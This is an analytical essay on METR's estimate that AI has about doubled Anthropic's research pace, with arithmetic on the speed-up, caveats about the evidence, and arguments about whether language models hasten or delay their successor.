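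METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The public evidence for this estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on how METR does the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, reasonable alternatives gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would undermine the headline estimate by making recent growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the newest models, which makes recent growth harder to measure.

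### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so something else must explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when it began.

This doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research. If the pace has doubled, the extra progress equals one unit of the old pace, and 80% of that is 0.8. Without AI's additional help the pace would be 1.2, so AI has made research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). The same calculation for METR's range gives:

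| Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Pace without the extra help from AI | Speed-up from AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Researchers were already using some AI in the earlier period, so the speed-up over working with none at all would be larger.

Anthropic's staff believe the effect is far greater. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regards these polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026)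 had similarly found that a survey in Anthropic's previous risk report provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled what such a figure could mean. He was giving a personal view, which some of his colleagues dispute.

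Suppose engineers used to split their time equally between coding and other work, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before. Then even instant coding could only double the output of code. An eightfold increase means engineers now produce more code per hour of other work, for example by trying ideas that weren't worth programming before. Those extra experiments are probably worth less on average than the ones they would have run anyway, so eight times the code is compatible with a 1.7-fold speed-up.

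There are some reasons to trust METR's judgment despite the missing evidence. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free tokens. Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. However, METR admits that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

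Anthropic's own statements don't suggest that it was trying to exaggerate the speed-up from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the speed-up at less than twofold in the public version of its August risk report. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

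### Which kind of research has sped up

METR's estimate is about models' scores on well-specified tasks, which software or another model can grade, so it measures how fast Anthropic improves its present kind of model. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Looking for a new learning method is among the messiest research tasks.

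Staff told METR that AI helps them mostly as an assistant and does little fully autonomously. It can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". McCandlish's remark about a roadmap suggests that specific techniques explain part of the speed-up. Outsiders can't tell whether people or models thought of those techniques, so they can't judge whether AI is helping with discovery as well as engineering.

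OpenAI's evidence is similar. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that a run of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027, but he notes that automation explains only a smaller part of the gains in 2026. Those pretraining advances would lower the loss of the present type of network. OpenAI's goal for March 2028, as quoted by The Indian Express, is an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", so the company isn't promising to replace deep learning.

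The evidence on autonomous discovery is weaker and mostly negative. In the Princeton-led study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents soon gave up their most ambitious goals, and models designed evaluations for METR that were not useful to its staff. Neither task was as hard as inventing a successor to deep learning. Agents that struggle with an assigned question are unlikely to find the right question for a new field. However, the Kirgis study was small, and the models have improved since.

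A human researcher can still choose the question and hand the engineering to AI. A search for a new method that would have taken ten years at the old pace will take six if AI speeds it up as much as METR's central estimate implies for Anthropic's work. If AI speeds up only the coding, and most of the ten years would have been spent thinking of the idea, the search might end a few months sooner.

### Does each improvement speed up the next?

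Some people expect to save much more than four years, because a better model would speed up the research that leads to the next one. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

Whether the process speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop and doubles the pace of research. If the next equally large improvement requires twice as much research, it also takes 12 months, and the process doesn't speed up. If it requires 1.5 times as much, it takes nine months. If it requires three times as much, it takes 18 months, even though research is moving twice as fast.

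Ramez Naam objects that the loop is too weak, because he estimates that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than in benchmarks. METR, by contrast, saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and it considers even faster acceleration a significant risk. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, so it isn't confident in this assessment. Naam and METR could both be right if progress continues at about its current, faster rate.

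The stepping-stone argument doesn't need a self-sustaining loop. Today's models would be a useful stage if they shortened a ten-year search to six years just once. The loop matters to people who expect superintelligence soon after general intelligence. It also matters if a faster search only leads to the limits of the present method. In that case, a laboratory could make spectacular progress in two years of automated research and still end up with a model that can't learn on the job.

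A slower loop runs through customers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold early in 2026. More revenue pays for more compute, so an accounts department that buys a subscription helps fund the research, whatever it thinks of AGI. Most of that money, though, goes into larger and better versions of the systems the department already uses.

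### The case that language models delay their successor

Chollet and LeCun worry that language models draw money and people away from other approaches. In June 2024 Chollet told Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their research and language models were taking attention away from everything else. Both men now run research companies that would benefit if more of the money went to alternatives, but that doesn't make them wrong.

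The complaint about publishing is easy to support. Google published the transformer in 2017, and any competitor could use it. In 2026 Anthropic let METR see estimates of its algorithmic progress, then removed them from the public report because they might help other developers. There may be good safety reasons for this, but if one of the techniques behind that progress contains a clue to a better method, university researchers won't find out about it.

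The complaint about people and money is harder to test, because a smaller share can still be a larger number. Suppose 200 of a field's 1,000 researchers work on alternatives to the dominant method. If a boom brings the total to 10,000 and only 5% work on alternatives, their share has fallen from 20%, but their number has risen to 500. Whether the search has sped up depends on whether the best people stayed, and on how much computing the 500 can afford when bidding against companies that are buying whole data centres.

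Researchers who work on alternatives can use the same AI agents as everyone else. A doctoral student with an odd idea and no money for programmers may gain more from a coding agent than a large laboratory does. But the speed-up METR measured came partly from models the public can't use. The Indian Express lists three unreleased ones whose training ended between July and October. The agents could also steer researchers back towards transformers, because their training data covers transformers far more than any rival.

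If the boom halves the effort that goes into alternatives, and AI makes the remaining effort 1.7 times as productive, the search moves at 85% of the speed it would otherwise have had, so language models have delayed their successor. If 60% of the effort survives, the models make roughly no difference, and if more survives, they have helped. Nobody has measured either number for research on alternatives. AMI Labs and Safe Superintelligence could help measure the productivity gain by publishing how much agents speed up their researchers' experiments, and how often an agent suggests an experiment that those researchers wouldn't have thought of.
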